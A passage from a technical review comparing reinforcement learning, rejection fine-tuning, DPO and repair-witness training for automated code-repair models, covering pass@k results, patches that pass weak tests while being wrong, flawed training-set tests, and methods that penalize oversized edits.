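*RLEF* has one of the clearest comparisons with supervised training, though its models solve programming contest problems rather than repair existing projects. After seeing which public tests fail, the model can revise its program up to twice, and PPO trains it on the final result. These revisions are a kind of repair, since the model uses the error messages to fix its own faulty program.

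For the supervised comparison, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B solve the training problems in the same way and kept the sessions that ended in a correct program. They fine-tuned both the 70B model and an 8B model on these sessions.

| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Supervised on successful sessions | 10.0% | 27.2% |
| Test reward | 16.0% | 40.1% |

Supervised training didn't help either model on the 165 test problems, but the test reward helped both. Most of the 8B model's gain came from using feedback. After reward training, its score rose from 10.5% to 16.0% when it could read the test results and revise its work, but fell from 11.8% to 9.7% when it wrote three independent programs without seeing any errors.

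To check whether the messages mattered, the researchers replaced them with messages from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The reward-trained models then corrected far fewer errors. The original models had often resubmitted the same program after seeing it fail. Examples of successful sessions apparently weren't enough to teach the models to respond to errors, though the supervised models again had a fixed dataset, while the reward-trained ones learned from new attempts over thousands of rounds.

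### New repairs, or more reliable ones?

Because a policy gradient can reinforce only what the model already writes, it may make existing repairs more likely without adding new ones. Researchers usually investigate this by comparing pass@1 with pass@$k$ for a large $k$. Here is a made-up example with two bugs, showing the chance of success on each attempt:

| | First bug | Second bug | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
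|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

Training nearly triples the average success rate on one attempt, but the original model is much better with 100 attempts because it still sometimes fixes the second bug.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one mathematics experiment, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on the test problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. For code, they list which problems the model could solve before and after reward training, among about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. The starting model solved 23, and the reward-trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

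They also found that supervised training on a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts. This makes sense, because the stronger model can provide solutions that the model being trained would almost never write itself. They suggest that agents might also avoid the limits of reward training, since feedback from the environment gives them new information during an attempt.

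Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine public reward-trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. From the curves alone, all four appeared to fall behind their starting models at large $k$, but only one difference was statistically significant, and it didn't survive correction for multiple comparisons. The tests often had little power to detect a small loss, so the results weaken the evidence for a crossover but don't rule one out.

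Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. Yang tested two reward-trained models on 542 short Python problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, both beat their starting model on the first attempt and did not fall significantly behind it when allowed more attempts. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did worse than their starting model at every number of attempts up to 64, because they hit the limit more often.

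Some crossovers held up under better conditions. On 1,060 new mathematics problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two small models fell behind their starting model between 11 and 63 attempts, but two larger models showed no significant loss. Most hard problems became easier after reward training. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which a model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. In separate controlled experiments, GRPO-trained models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, while a supervised model stayed ahead of it up to 4,096.

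Another objection is that pass@$k$ gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a mathematics answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the reward-trained model stays ahead at large $k$ on some benchmarks. Yue and colleagues reply that it is almost impossible to write code that passes a full set of tests by guessing. That is reasonable for contest problems with many tests, but a repair benchmark may have only one test that exposes the bug. With enough attempts, a model might pass by writing `int best = -3;` without finding a real fix.

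In repair and closely related coding tasks, reward-trained models have stayed ahead with several attempts, though often by less:

| Study | Comparison | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Supervised → reward | 20.5% → 35.7% (1) | 43.0% → 54.6% (10) |
| *SWE-Master* | Supervised → reward | 57.8% → 61.4% (1) | 70.2% → 70.8% (8) |
| *BoostAPR* | Supervised → reward | 23.4% → 40.7% (1) | 25.7% → 44.3% (4) |
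| *RLEF*, 70B | Original → reward | 27.5% → 40.1% (3) | 50.3% → 54.5% (100) |

*RLEF* counts each revised program as an attempt, and its last column allows ten final submissions.

Golubev and colleagues have the best evidence in code repair that reward training does more than make the first attempt more reliable. Within ten attempts, it added about 58 solved problems out of 500. Even so, their final model solved 39.0% with one attempt, while the supervised model solved 43.0% within ten, so a perfect choice among ten supervised attempts would still have beaten one reward-trained attempt. SWE-Master's results look more like a gain in reliability, because the difference nearly disappears with eight attempts. BoostAPR's results with four attempts are weak evidence either way, because it sampled at a low temperature, which makes the patches similar.

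None of these repair studies goes beyond ten attempts, and the crossovers in mathematics usually appear later. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found reward-trained models ahead at every $k$ up to 32 on 90 mathematics problems, though they could still fall behind at larger $k$. In Bunel and colleagues' Karel experiment, the cross-entropy model had overtaken the reward-trained one by 50 candidates. A repair model trained with cross-entropy might also overtake a reward-trained one given hundreds of attempts, but few developers would pay for that many, and they would need good tests to find the right patch among them.

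Reward training can also help a model fix very hard bugs. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) sets aside bugs that its model fails to fix in 16 attempts and trains on the rest. As the model improves, it fixes some of the hard bugs often enough for them to return to the training set. Sixteen failures don't prove that the model could never have fixed a bug, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. Similarly, Mehta and colleagues report a rise from 0.0% to 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, but the initial score doesn't prove that the original model could never have solved any of them. On DeepSWE, they found that most of the original model's failed attempts were near misses, which suggests that much of the gain there came from completing repairs that the model could already almost make.

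## Can cross-entropy on test-approved patches match reinforcement learning?

The target patches for cross-entropy training can come from any source, not just developers. A script can run the tests on candidate patches and keep the ones that pass for the model to train on. On small functions, with a limit of a few hundred test runs, versions of this method have beaten GRPO by a wide margin. With tens of thousands of sampled patches, the results conflict, and the outcome seems to depend on whether the model keeps generating new patches during training.

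### Rejection fine-tuning with SWE-Gym

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built the collection of 2,438 Python issues that BoostAPR later used. They ran agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these issues and kept 491 sessions that ended in a passing patch. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on those sessions raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The share of problems on which the model got stuck, repeating the same action three times in a row, fell from 29.4% to 23.8%.

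The model's own successes were less useful as training data. Pan and colleagues had the fine-tuned model attempt each issue six times, which gave 868 successful sessions. They then retrained the original model on these and the 491 earlier sessions. It solved 8.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained problems, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on the 491 alone. In a different framework, which restricts the agent to a fixed workflow, two rounds of self-training raised a 7B model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, but a 32B model's only from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two problems. Golubev and colleagues, however, nearly doubled their model's score by training it on its own successes.

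One likely problem is that easy bugs supply most of the successes. If a model attempts two bugs 30 times each, fixing one in 90% of attempts and the other in 3%, it produces about 27 successful sessions for the easy bug and one for the hard bug. In the fixed-workflow experiments, Pan and colleagues kept at most two sessions per bug, which worked slightly better than keeping them all.

### How much does the test filter add?

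When a stronger model writes the sessions, the student could be learning mainly from the teacher's skill, with the tests adding little. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) separated the two effects using sessions from *SWE-smith* (2025), which follows the same recipe as SWE-Gym but gets most of its bugs by damaging working code. Of about 25,000 sessions, 61% had failed, and rejection fine-tuning would normally discard those. The student was again Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

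| Training sessions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Training on failures alone produced about 90% of the improvement from training on successes. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating a stronger agent, and the test filter added only about 2.4 points. This makes sense, because an agent that submits a wrong patch may still have searched the project and edited files competently.

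For the last row, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every step of the failed sessions. Harmful steps stayed in the text, but the loss skipped their tokens, so the student could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. This beat plain rejection fine-tuning by 1.3 points, about the same as the average difference between two training runs with different random seeds (1.1 points). A separate comparison on failed sessions, with five training runs, found a similar gain, so the effect is probably real but small. In a check against 444 human-labelled steps, the judge caught only 28% of the harmful ones.

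### Learning from pairs of passing and failing patches

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses failures in another way. It takes a preferred patch $y^+$ and a rejected patch $y^-$ for the same bug, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move. Test results decide which patch is which, and after that training needs no more test runs. Take the three patches for `largest`, where A doesn't compile, B uses `Integer.MIN_VALUE` and works, and C is the reference. If B is preferred to A, the first DPO step raises B's logit by $\beta/2$, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. Cross-entropy on B would have lowered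 C too.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two patches' log-probabilities. It can therefore fall even when the passing patch becomes less likely, as long as the failing patch's probability drops by a larger factor. A variant called DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the passing patch's probability drops below its starting value.

*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO-Positive in AdaPatcher, a system that repairs short Python programs with as few changes as possible. After supervised training, a 7B model generated repairs, and tests separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Each preference pair contained a correct repair with fewer changes and an incorrect one with more. Preference training hardly changed the results. On 1,668 test programs, the share repaired fell from 32.07% to 31.95%, a loss of two programs, and the share of lines left unchanged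 rose from 56.78% to 57.18%.

In *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a study of single-line bugs in Python programs, DPO fixed about 10 percentage points more bugs than rejection fine-tuning with a 4B model and 9 more with a 9B model. Both methods drew on the same 16 sampled repairs per bug from each starting model. Rejection fine-tuning used the best two passing repairs, while DPO paired the best two repairs with the worst two. DPO's gains closed 74% and 54% of the gap to GRPO without any new patches. The two methods also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data, but the result suggests that rejection fine-tuning loses useful information by discarding failed repairs.

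### Repair witnesses

DPO can train a model away from a bad patch, but the model still needs a correct patch of its own to move toward. *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (November 2026) finds one for each failure in a bank of programs that have already passed the tests for each training function. When the model writes a faulty program, a script finds the most similar program in the bank, called the repair witness, and the method trains the model to write that program instead. This takes no extra verifier call (one run of the tests on one program), because the witness has already passed.

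The script removes comments and formatting, gives local variables standard names, and then measures similarity by edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace. Suppose the bank for `largest` holds B and C. The faulty `int best = number[0];` is one token away from C and four from B, so its witness is C. If the model had written `Integer.MAX_VALUE`, the witness would be B. Different mistakes on the same bug can therefore have different targets, whereas ordinary supervised training always uses the one reference patch.

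For a batch of sampled programs, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\operatorname{mean}_i\left[\hat{A}_i\, s_\theta(y_i) + \lambda\, s_\theta(t_i)\right]$$

where $s_\theta(z)$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to program $z$ when it sees the bug, and the mean covers the whole batch. The first term in the brackets gives a policy gradient. Each program $y_i$ has a reward of 1 or 0, and its advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is that reward minus the average for the same bug. The second term, with the minus sign outside the brackets, is cross-entropy on a target $t_i$. If the program passed, the target is the program itself. If it failed, the target is its witness, or nothing if the bank is empty. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

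The model initially gives patches A, B and C for `largest` probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the step on their logits when the model samples two patches.

| Patches sampled | Policy gradient (A, B, C) | Cross-entropy (A, B, C) | Total (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | -0.25, +0.25, 0 | -0.50, +0.20, +0.30 | -0.75, +0.45, +0.30 |
| A and A | 0, 0, 0 | -0.50, -0.30, +0.80 | -0.50, -0.30, +0.80 |

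When both sampled patches fail, the policy gradient vanishes, but the cross-entropy term still trains the model toward a correct patch. It also lowers the probability of B, another patch that works, so program aliasing returns whenever the model doesn't sample B.

The method has three variants:

- *Online witnesses* use the full loss above.
- *Offline witnesses* drop the policy gradient and sample nothing during training. The script finds the bank program closest to each training bug's faulty code, and the model trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy.
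- *Success-projected witnesses* replace passing programs with their nearest bank program too, and keep the policy gradient.

### Results with 400 verifier calls

In the main experiment, the model repairs human-written bugs in short Python functions from HumanEvalFix, with a stricter set of tests. The model first writes 16 programs for each function from its description. Programs that fail become training bugs, and those that pass go into the bank along with a reference solution. Each online method then gets 400 verifier calls. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, which fixed 17.1% of the held-out bugs before training.

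| Training | Calls during training | Bugs fixed | Fixed with a program outside the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 400 | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 400 | 45.6% | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy on random bank programs | 0 | 72.0% | – |
| Offline witnesses | 0 | 74.4% | 35.8% |
| Online witnesses | 400 | 75.5% | 53.5% |

Training on offline witnesses gave nearly twice GRPO's score without running any tests during training. Choosing the nearest program rather than a random one added only 2.4 points to the final score here, though it added 4 to 7 points on two smaller models. Most of the advantage therefore comes from having correct programs for the training functions, whether or not they are the nearest ones. The policy gradient contributed even less, since online witnesses reached 75.1% without it, while the policy gradient alone reached 32.4%.

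Averaged over three models, success-projected witnesses fixed about 4 percentage points more bugs than online witnesses, but far more of their fixes were copied from the bank. Online witnesses are better at finding new solutions, presumably because the model can keep its own successes.

GRPO had very little to learn from, because in 78% to 98% of its updates, depending on the model, all four programs in the group got the same reward, which produced no gradient. For Qwen3-14B the share was 85%. If that model had a 17% chance of fixing each bug, only 47% of groups would have had identical rewards. Its chances must therefore have varied widely between bugs, with some almost never fixed and others almost always fixed. Groups of eight hardly helped, since 83.5% of them still had identical rewards.

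Uniform groups are also common when a model does well. In Zhan and colleagues' main run, a reward from the tests alone would have given no signal in 65% of groups of six patches, usually because every patch had passed.

### How far do the witness results reach?

Online witnesses beat GRPO in all 19 combinations of model and task in the study, with models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. But all the tasks were short functions, no repair could exceed 768 tokens, and the Qwen models had step-by-step reasoning switched off. Nobody has shown that the method works on whole repositories.

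The held-out bugs are also easier than they sound, because each is a new bug in a function whose correct versions were training targets. A model could ignore the faulty code and write the function from memory. About half of the offline model's fixes reproduced a program from the bank. Excluding those, it scored 35.8%, about the same as GRPO. Online witnesses look better by this measure, since they scored 53.5% with bank programs excluded, which is higher than GRPO's total score, but a small variation on a memorised program would still count as new. For Qwen3-14B there were only 27 held-out bugs, and the study's confidence intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of bugs.

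Functions absent from both the training set and the bank are a fairer test. On MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, two other sets of Python problems, the bank held only programs the model had written.

| Benchmark and model | Calls | Training functions, GRPO | Training functions, witnesses | Unseen functions, GRPO | Unseen functions, witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, Qwen3-1.7B | 400 | 0.3% | 22.6% | 0.3% | 11.9% |
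| MBPP+, Qwen3-1.7B | 1,200 | 2.9% | 35.9% | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| MBPP+, SmolLM3-3B | 400 | 14.8% | 31.4% | 11.8% | 22.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 400 | 1.2% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 10.6% |

The models generalized somewhat, but they scored about 30% to 60% lower on unseen functions than on the training functions. Tripling the training budget on MBPP+ added 13 points on the training functions and only 3 on the unseen ones.

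In six further transfer tests, witness-trained models also beat GRPO-trained ones. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fixed 42.3% of the bugs in 69 unseen HumanEvalFix functions after witness training, compared with 9.3% after GRPO and 5.1% before training. Some of this gain may come from learning something simpler than how to repair bugs, such as changing the faulty code instead of returning it unchanged. The same model reached 34.6% after training only on bugs in two Tower of Hanoi functions, which can't have taught it much about the other 69.

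GRPO also had room to improve with more calls. On the Tower of Hanoi bugs, Qwen3-14B started at 43.0% and was at 41.9% after 400 calls of GRPO, but it reached 68.3% after 1,600. With witnesses from a bank of its own programs, it reached 93.6% in 230 calls, including the 102 used to build the bank. The witness method needed far fewer calls, but this doesn't show where GRPO would level off. Even 1,600 calls is very few for reinforcement learning, since BoostAPR's PPO stage scored 76,800 patches.

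### Why do the comparisons disagree?

Three studies compare GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on the same model and bugs, and they disagree about which is better.

| Study | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BoostAPR*, 32B | 23.4% | 37.5% | 36.1% |
| *Failed Rollouts Still Teach*, 14B | 17.1% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 4B | 36.5% | 41.2% | 55.1% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 9B | 41.2% | 47.9% | 63.9% |

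The number of patches doesn't explain this, because Zhan and colleagues' rejection fine-tuning had more of them than GRPO did. It drew on 16 repairs for each of 5,274 bugs, or about 84,000. Their GRPO run used about 63,000, from 328 steps of 32 bugs with six repairs each.

The more likely explanation is when the model wrote the repairs. All 84,000 came from the starting model, so rejection fine-tuning could only make the model's output more like the best of those repairs. GRPO kept sampling from the improving model, which could fix bugs that the starting model couldn't. In *Failed Rollouts Still Teach*, rejection fine-tuning also used fresh samples at every update, and it beat GRPO on all three models where the two were compared. BoostAPR calls its version "rejection-sampling RL", which suggests that it used fresh samples too. Rejection fine-tuning on fresh samples is a policy gradient with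 a 0/1 reward and no baseline, so it should behave much like GRPO.

Rejection fine-tuning can even do better than GRPO on a small budget. When all four programs in a group pass, GRPO gets no signal from the reward, but rejection fine-tuning still trains on them. This extra signal is useful early on, when most groups contain programs that all get the same reward. It probably matters less over a long run, because it comes from bugs that the model already fixes reliably.

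The starting success rate must also matter, since GRPO needs groups with mixed results. GRPO did best where the starting model already fixed 36% to 41% of the bugs. But a high starting rate isn't enough when the call budget is small. After offline witness training had brought Qwen3-14B to 74.4%, 400 calls of GRPO raised it only to 75.6%, while 400 calls of online witnesses raised it to 84.1%.

The source of the targets matters more for the witness results than for these three comparisons. A model's own programs can be better targets than a reference because they are closer to what it would write. On the 18 functions where Qwen3-14B had written at least one correct program by itself, online witnesses fixed 86.6% of held-out bugs with a bank of the model's own programs and 82.1% with the bank that included reference solutions. But over all 27 functions, the self-written bank did worse (65.5%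 against 75.5%) because it started empty for the other nine.

A bank is also harder to fill for real projects. Most training bugs come with only one patch, the developer's, and a model that rarely succeeds won't add many more. With a single program in the bank, every failure has the same witness, so offline witness training becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference patch.

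## When tests pass, is the repair correct and no larger than needed?

A patch that passes its tests is often incorrect or larger than needed. On SWE-bench Verified, estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about one in ten to one in five. A test reward also doesn't favor small edits, and one study found that models trained with it change correct programs more often. Stronger tests improved training in the one controlled experiment on the question. Programs for detecting overfitting patches are still too inaccurate to use as a reward. These findings cover attempts to repair the code, not deliberate evasion of the tests.

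### Overfitting from GenProg to coding agents

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2015 studies that made overfitting a central worry in program repair. In one, Zichao Qi and colleagues reran patches from earlier repair tools. Some patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and others passed but broke the program. The test scripts were partly at fault. Some checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output, and for bugs in the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter was itself used in judging the test results.

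Edward Smith and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and withheld a second, independently written set. Patches did better on the second set when the tests used during repair were stronger. Novice programmers' patches also overfitted, and making patches as small as possible didn't eliminate overfitting.

Later, Fan Long and Martin Rinard found that two repair tools could generate orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct ones. Widening the range of candidate patches led to fewer correct repairs when a tool accepted an early patch that passed.

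Language models seem to produce wrong patches less often than older repair tools, but most of their patches that pass the tests can still be wrong. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, assembled two sets of Defects4J patches that passed the tests and that people had labeled. Of the 819 patches from ten older tools, 84% overfitted, meaning they passed the tests but were incorrect, compared with 63% of the 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model. The two sets cover different numbers of bugs, so the gap is only a rough guide.

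Revising a patch until it passes can add more wrong patches than right ones. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, models attempted 449 Python problems using tests from a separate generator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed the generated tests on 229 problems, but 50 of those failed the hidden official tests. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The net gain was 22 passing patches, 14 of them wrong. GPT-4o also gained 22, 13 of them wrong. No weights changed in this experiment, but a test reward similarly favors patches that pass during training.

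### How many passing patches are wrong?

SWE-bench's usual check skips test files that the developer's fix didn't touch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed the usual check. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also built PatchDiff, which generates tests to find inputs on which a patch and the developer's fix behave differently, and it flagged 260 patches (29.6%).

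A patch that differs from the reference may still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but they couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct. They estimate that weak tests overstated resolution rates by 6.2 percentage points on average.

The raw counts give a similar figure. If 22 in every 77 flagged patches are wrong, there are about 74 wrong patches among those flagged. Another 23 failed the developers' tests without being flagged, which brings the total to 6.5% of the 1,500 attempts (three systems on 500 problems). This counts every unsettled patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise the figure to about 18%.

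In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. They first wrote tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never exercise. Then they generated plausible wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), equivalent to a drop of about 14.6 percentage points in resolution rate. The leading agent's resolution rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

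Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches semantically wrong, but the tests can't establish that all of them are. For 53 of the 500 problems, their first version contained new tests tied to details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but some may remain.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an incorrect patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 agent that passed the official test. The patch was meant to fix a function in seaborn, a Python plotting library, that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to x and y data. The test blanks out x and y in the same rows, so it doesn't cover rows in which only one is missing.

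Project maintainers are stricter still. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers decided whether they would accept agents' patches into their projects, and their approval rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score. That gap is adjusted for their strictness toward human patches, since they approved only 68% of 47 that the projects had actually merged. Maintainers can reject a working patch for its style or size, so the gap doesn't measure incorrectness alone.

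### Loose and over-strict tests in the training data

Weak tests make benchmark scores misleading, and in a training set they change the model itself. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 repair tasks from three public training sets. Every task had passed the standard check that its tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference.

For each task, a language model acting as judge could write patches and score them with the actual training reward. If a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward, the judge called the tests too loose. It called them too strict if a patch that fixed the bug differently from the reference earned nothing.

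| Training set | Tasks | Tests too loose | Tests too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 28.1% | 8.0% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 21.8% | 23.1% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| All | 17,861 | 30.0% | 17.6% |

One loose test comes from Pillow, a Python imaging library, where a bug causes an error when inverting a black-and-white image. The test calls the function but ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

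An over-strict test comes from `walinuxagent`, software that runs on Linux machines in Microsoft's cloud. A user reported that the help message left out the `-show-configuration` option. The judge wrote a patch that added the option and confirmed that it appeared in the help text. The patch scored 0 because its `usage()` still printed the message, and the test requires `usage()` to return it as a string, as it does in the developer's fix.

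If GRPO samples eight correct patches for this bug and only one happens to return a string, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get -0.38 each. Training then pushes the model away from seven correct repairs and toward an implementation detail that the bug report never mentions. This is the same program aliasing problem that a test reward was supposed to solve.

Sometimes a patch fails because the task description doesn't match what the tests require. One report about Cookiecutter, a project-template tool, is a request to keep existing files when a user's script fails. Two of the three key tests require the files to be kept after a different kind of error, so a patch that did exactly what the user asked received no reward. Liu and colleagues had the judge rewrite the descriptions of 1,233 such tasks to state what the tests require.

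The rewards in this audit came from real test runs, but a language model judged which patches were actually correct, and nobody independently reran the experiments. The language model could also have missed shortcuts, which would make the reported rate of loose tests too low.

### Passing by editing more

A correct patch can still be larger than necessary. Someone has to review every changed line, and an unnecessary change can break behavior that no test covers. A test-only reward doesn't account for either problem, so a one-line fix to `largest` and a complete rewrite both earn 1 if they pass the tests.

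Zhan and colleagues tracked edit size while training Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on programs with single-line bugs, using a reward based only on tests. At first, the average edit grew and shrank with the pass rate. Once the pass rate began to level off, the average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines.

The trained model was also worse at leaving correct code alone. Given 1,512 programs without bugs, the original model returned 30.6% unchanged and the GRPO-trained model 19.3%. Every program in training had a bug, so the training data included no cases where the right answer was to change nothing.

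These low rates are partly due to the prompt, which was to fix the bugs. When the researchers instead asked the models to check for bugs first and return correct code as it was, the original model left 68.3% of the programs unchanged, still more than the GRPO-trained model's 51.4%.

The paper overstates the role of test-only rewards when it calls them the root cause of over-editing. The original model already edited too much, and the reward did not penalize this. On held-out bugs, the GRPO-trained model edited 13.8 lines on average, down from 15.3 for the original model, but the share of edited lines that the repair needed fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. The trained model altered more correct programs than the original did but broke slightly fewer of them (17.8% against 19.3%).

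### Penalizing large edits

One remedy is to penalize large edits. EA-GRPO, the method from *QiMeng-PRepair*, does this only when at least 80% of a group's patches pass. It then reduces the reward for each passing patch by up to 5%, with larger reductions for larger edits. RECAP, another method, trains a second model to trim patches and correct them where necessary.

The table compares these methods with others on the 4B model. The training examples for rejection fine-tuning and DPO were selected to favor patches with fewer unnecessary lines, so both methods also used some information about edit size.

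| Training | Bugs fixed | Lines edited | Share of edited lines needed | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 15.3 | 35.8% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Rejection fine-tuning (SFT) | 41.2% | 10.2 | 39.7% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 51.5% | 8.7 | 40.5% | 30.6% | 17.7% |
| GRPO, tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| RECAP | 38.1% | 2.9 | 59.8% | 39.6% | 18.2% |
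| EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 | 58.6% | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% | 13.5% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that optimizing edit size reduces the number of bugs fixed. Comparing RECAP with GRPO, which reached 55.1%, is unfair because RECAP started from the untrained model's patches and raised their repair rate slightly, from 36.5% to 38.1%. EA-GRPO fixed fewer bugs than GRPO by 1.8 points here and 4.6 points with a 9B model, but it fixed 1 point more with a 27B model. EA-GRPO's penalty on edit size seems to reduce repairs slightly at most, and it removed most of the excess editing.

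### Rewarding only the lines that make the repair

PreciseCoder, the method Zhan and colleagues propose, checks which of the model's edits do any work. It scores a patch as follows:

1. Split the model's changes into blocks and match them with the blocks of the reference repair.
2. Take the fully repaired program, remove the reference fix for one fault, and insert the model's matching block.
3. Run the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for that fault.
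4. Find the smallest part of the block that still repairs the fault. Those are the lines the repair needed.
5. Repeat this for every fault.

Write $m$ for the number of faults and $\ell$ for the number of lines the model edited. For fault $i$, $\text{fix}_i$ is 1 if the model gets credit and 0 otherwise, $e_i$ is the number of lines needed, and $r_i$ is the number of lines in the reference fix. Then

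$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \text{fix}_i \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i \text{fix}_i \min(e_i,\ r_i + \epsilon)$$

Recall is the share of faults repaired, and it counts as 1 if the whole program passes its tests. Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed, with an allowance $\epsilon$ that lets a fix run a few lines longer than the reference. The reward is two thirds of the test result plus one third of $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

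Suppose a model repairs `largest` with `int best = Integer.MIN_VALUE;` and also rewrites the comparison inside the loop. The program passes, but only one of the two edited lines needed to change, so precision is 0.5, $F_1$ is 0.67 and the reward is 0.89. Without the second edit, the reward would be 1, even though `Integer.MIN_VALUE` differs from the reference.

Replacing one fix at a time also gives credit for partial repairs. If a model repairs one of two faults, or repairs the only fault but breaks something elsewhere, the test result is 0 but recall is above 0. Returning the buggy code unchanged scores 0, whereas rewarding the fraction of tests passed can give it credit for tests it already passes.

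PreciseCoder normalizes the test result and $F_1$ separately within each group before combining them. With groups of six and a weight of one third on $F_1$, a passing patch always has a higher advantage than a failing one in the same group. When all six patches pass, $F_1$ still ranks them by how many unnecessary lines they contain.

Zhan and colleagues say the method works better than a plain size penalty because small edits are only weakly associated with passing the tests. In the 4B model's samples, passing the tests had a correlation of 0.13 with small edits and above 0.62 with $F_1$.

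With the 4B model, PreciseCoder matched GRPO's pass rate while editing about three lines instead of 14. With the 9B model, it fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with GRPO's 63.9%, and again edited three lines. With the 27B model, it fixed 79.3%, compared with 76.3%. The PreciseCoder figures for the two smaller models are averages of three runs, which varied by one or two points.

PreciseCoder training also led to smaller edits than GRPO on real projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model solved 32.7% of the problems after PreciseCoder training and 28.1% after GRPO. Its successful patches were on average 29% larger than the developers' after PreciseCoder training and 58% larger after GRPO.

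Two simpler changes each achieved part of this. A model trained with a reward that combined the test result with recall alone fixed 57.2% of the bugs with 3.8-line edits, even though the reward did not penalize extra lines. This may be because large rewrites rarely match a single reference fix closely enough to be rewarded. Another version of GRPO added correct programs to the training set and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged. The 4B model then left 73.7% of the correct test programs unchanged and its edits to buggy ones shrank to 3.8 lines, but it fixed only 50.6% of the bugs.

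Like cross-entropy, PreciseCoder needs a reference repair for every training bug, but the model doesn't have to reproduce that repair's text. The extra test runs add 5–7% to training time. The method does not address overfitting. For example, the patch `int best = -3;` would receive the full reward because it passes both original tests for `largest` and changes one line.

### Do stronger tests improve training?

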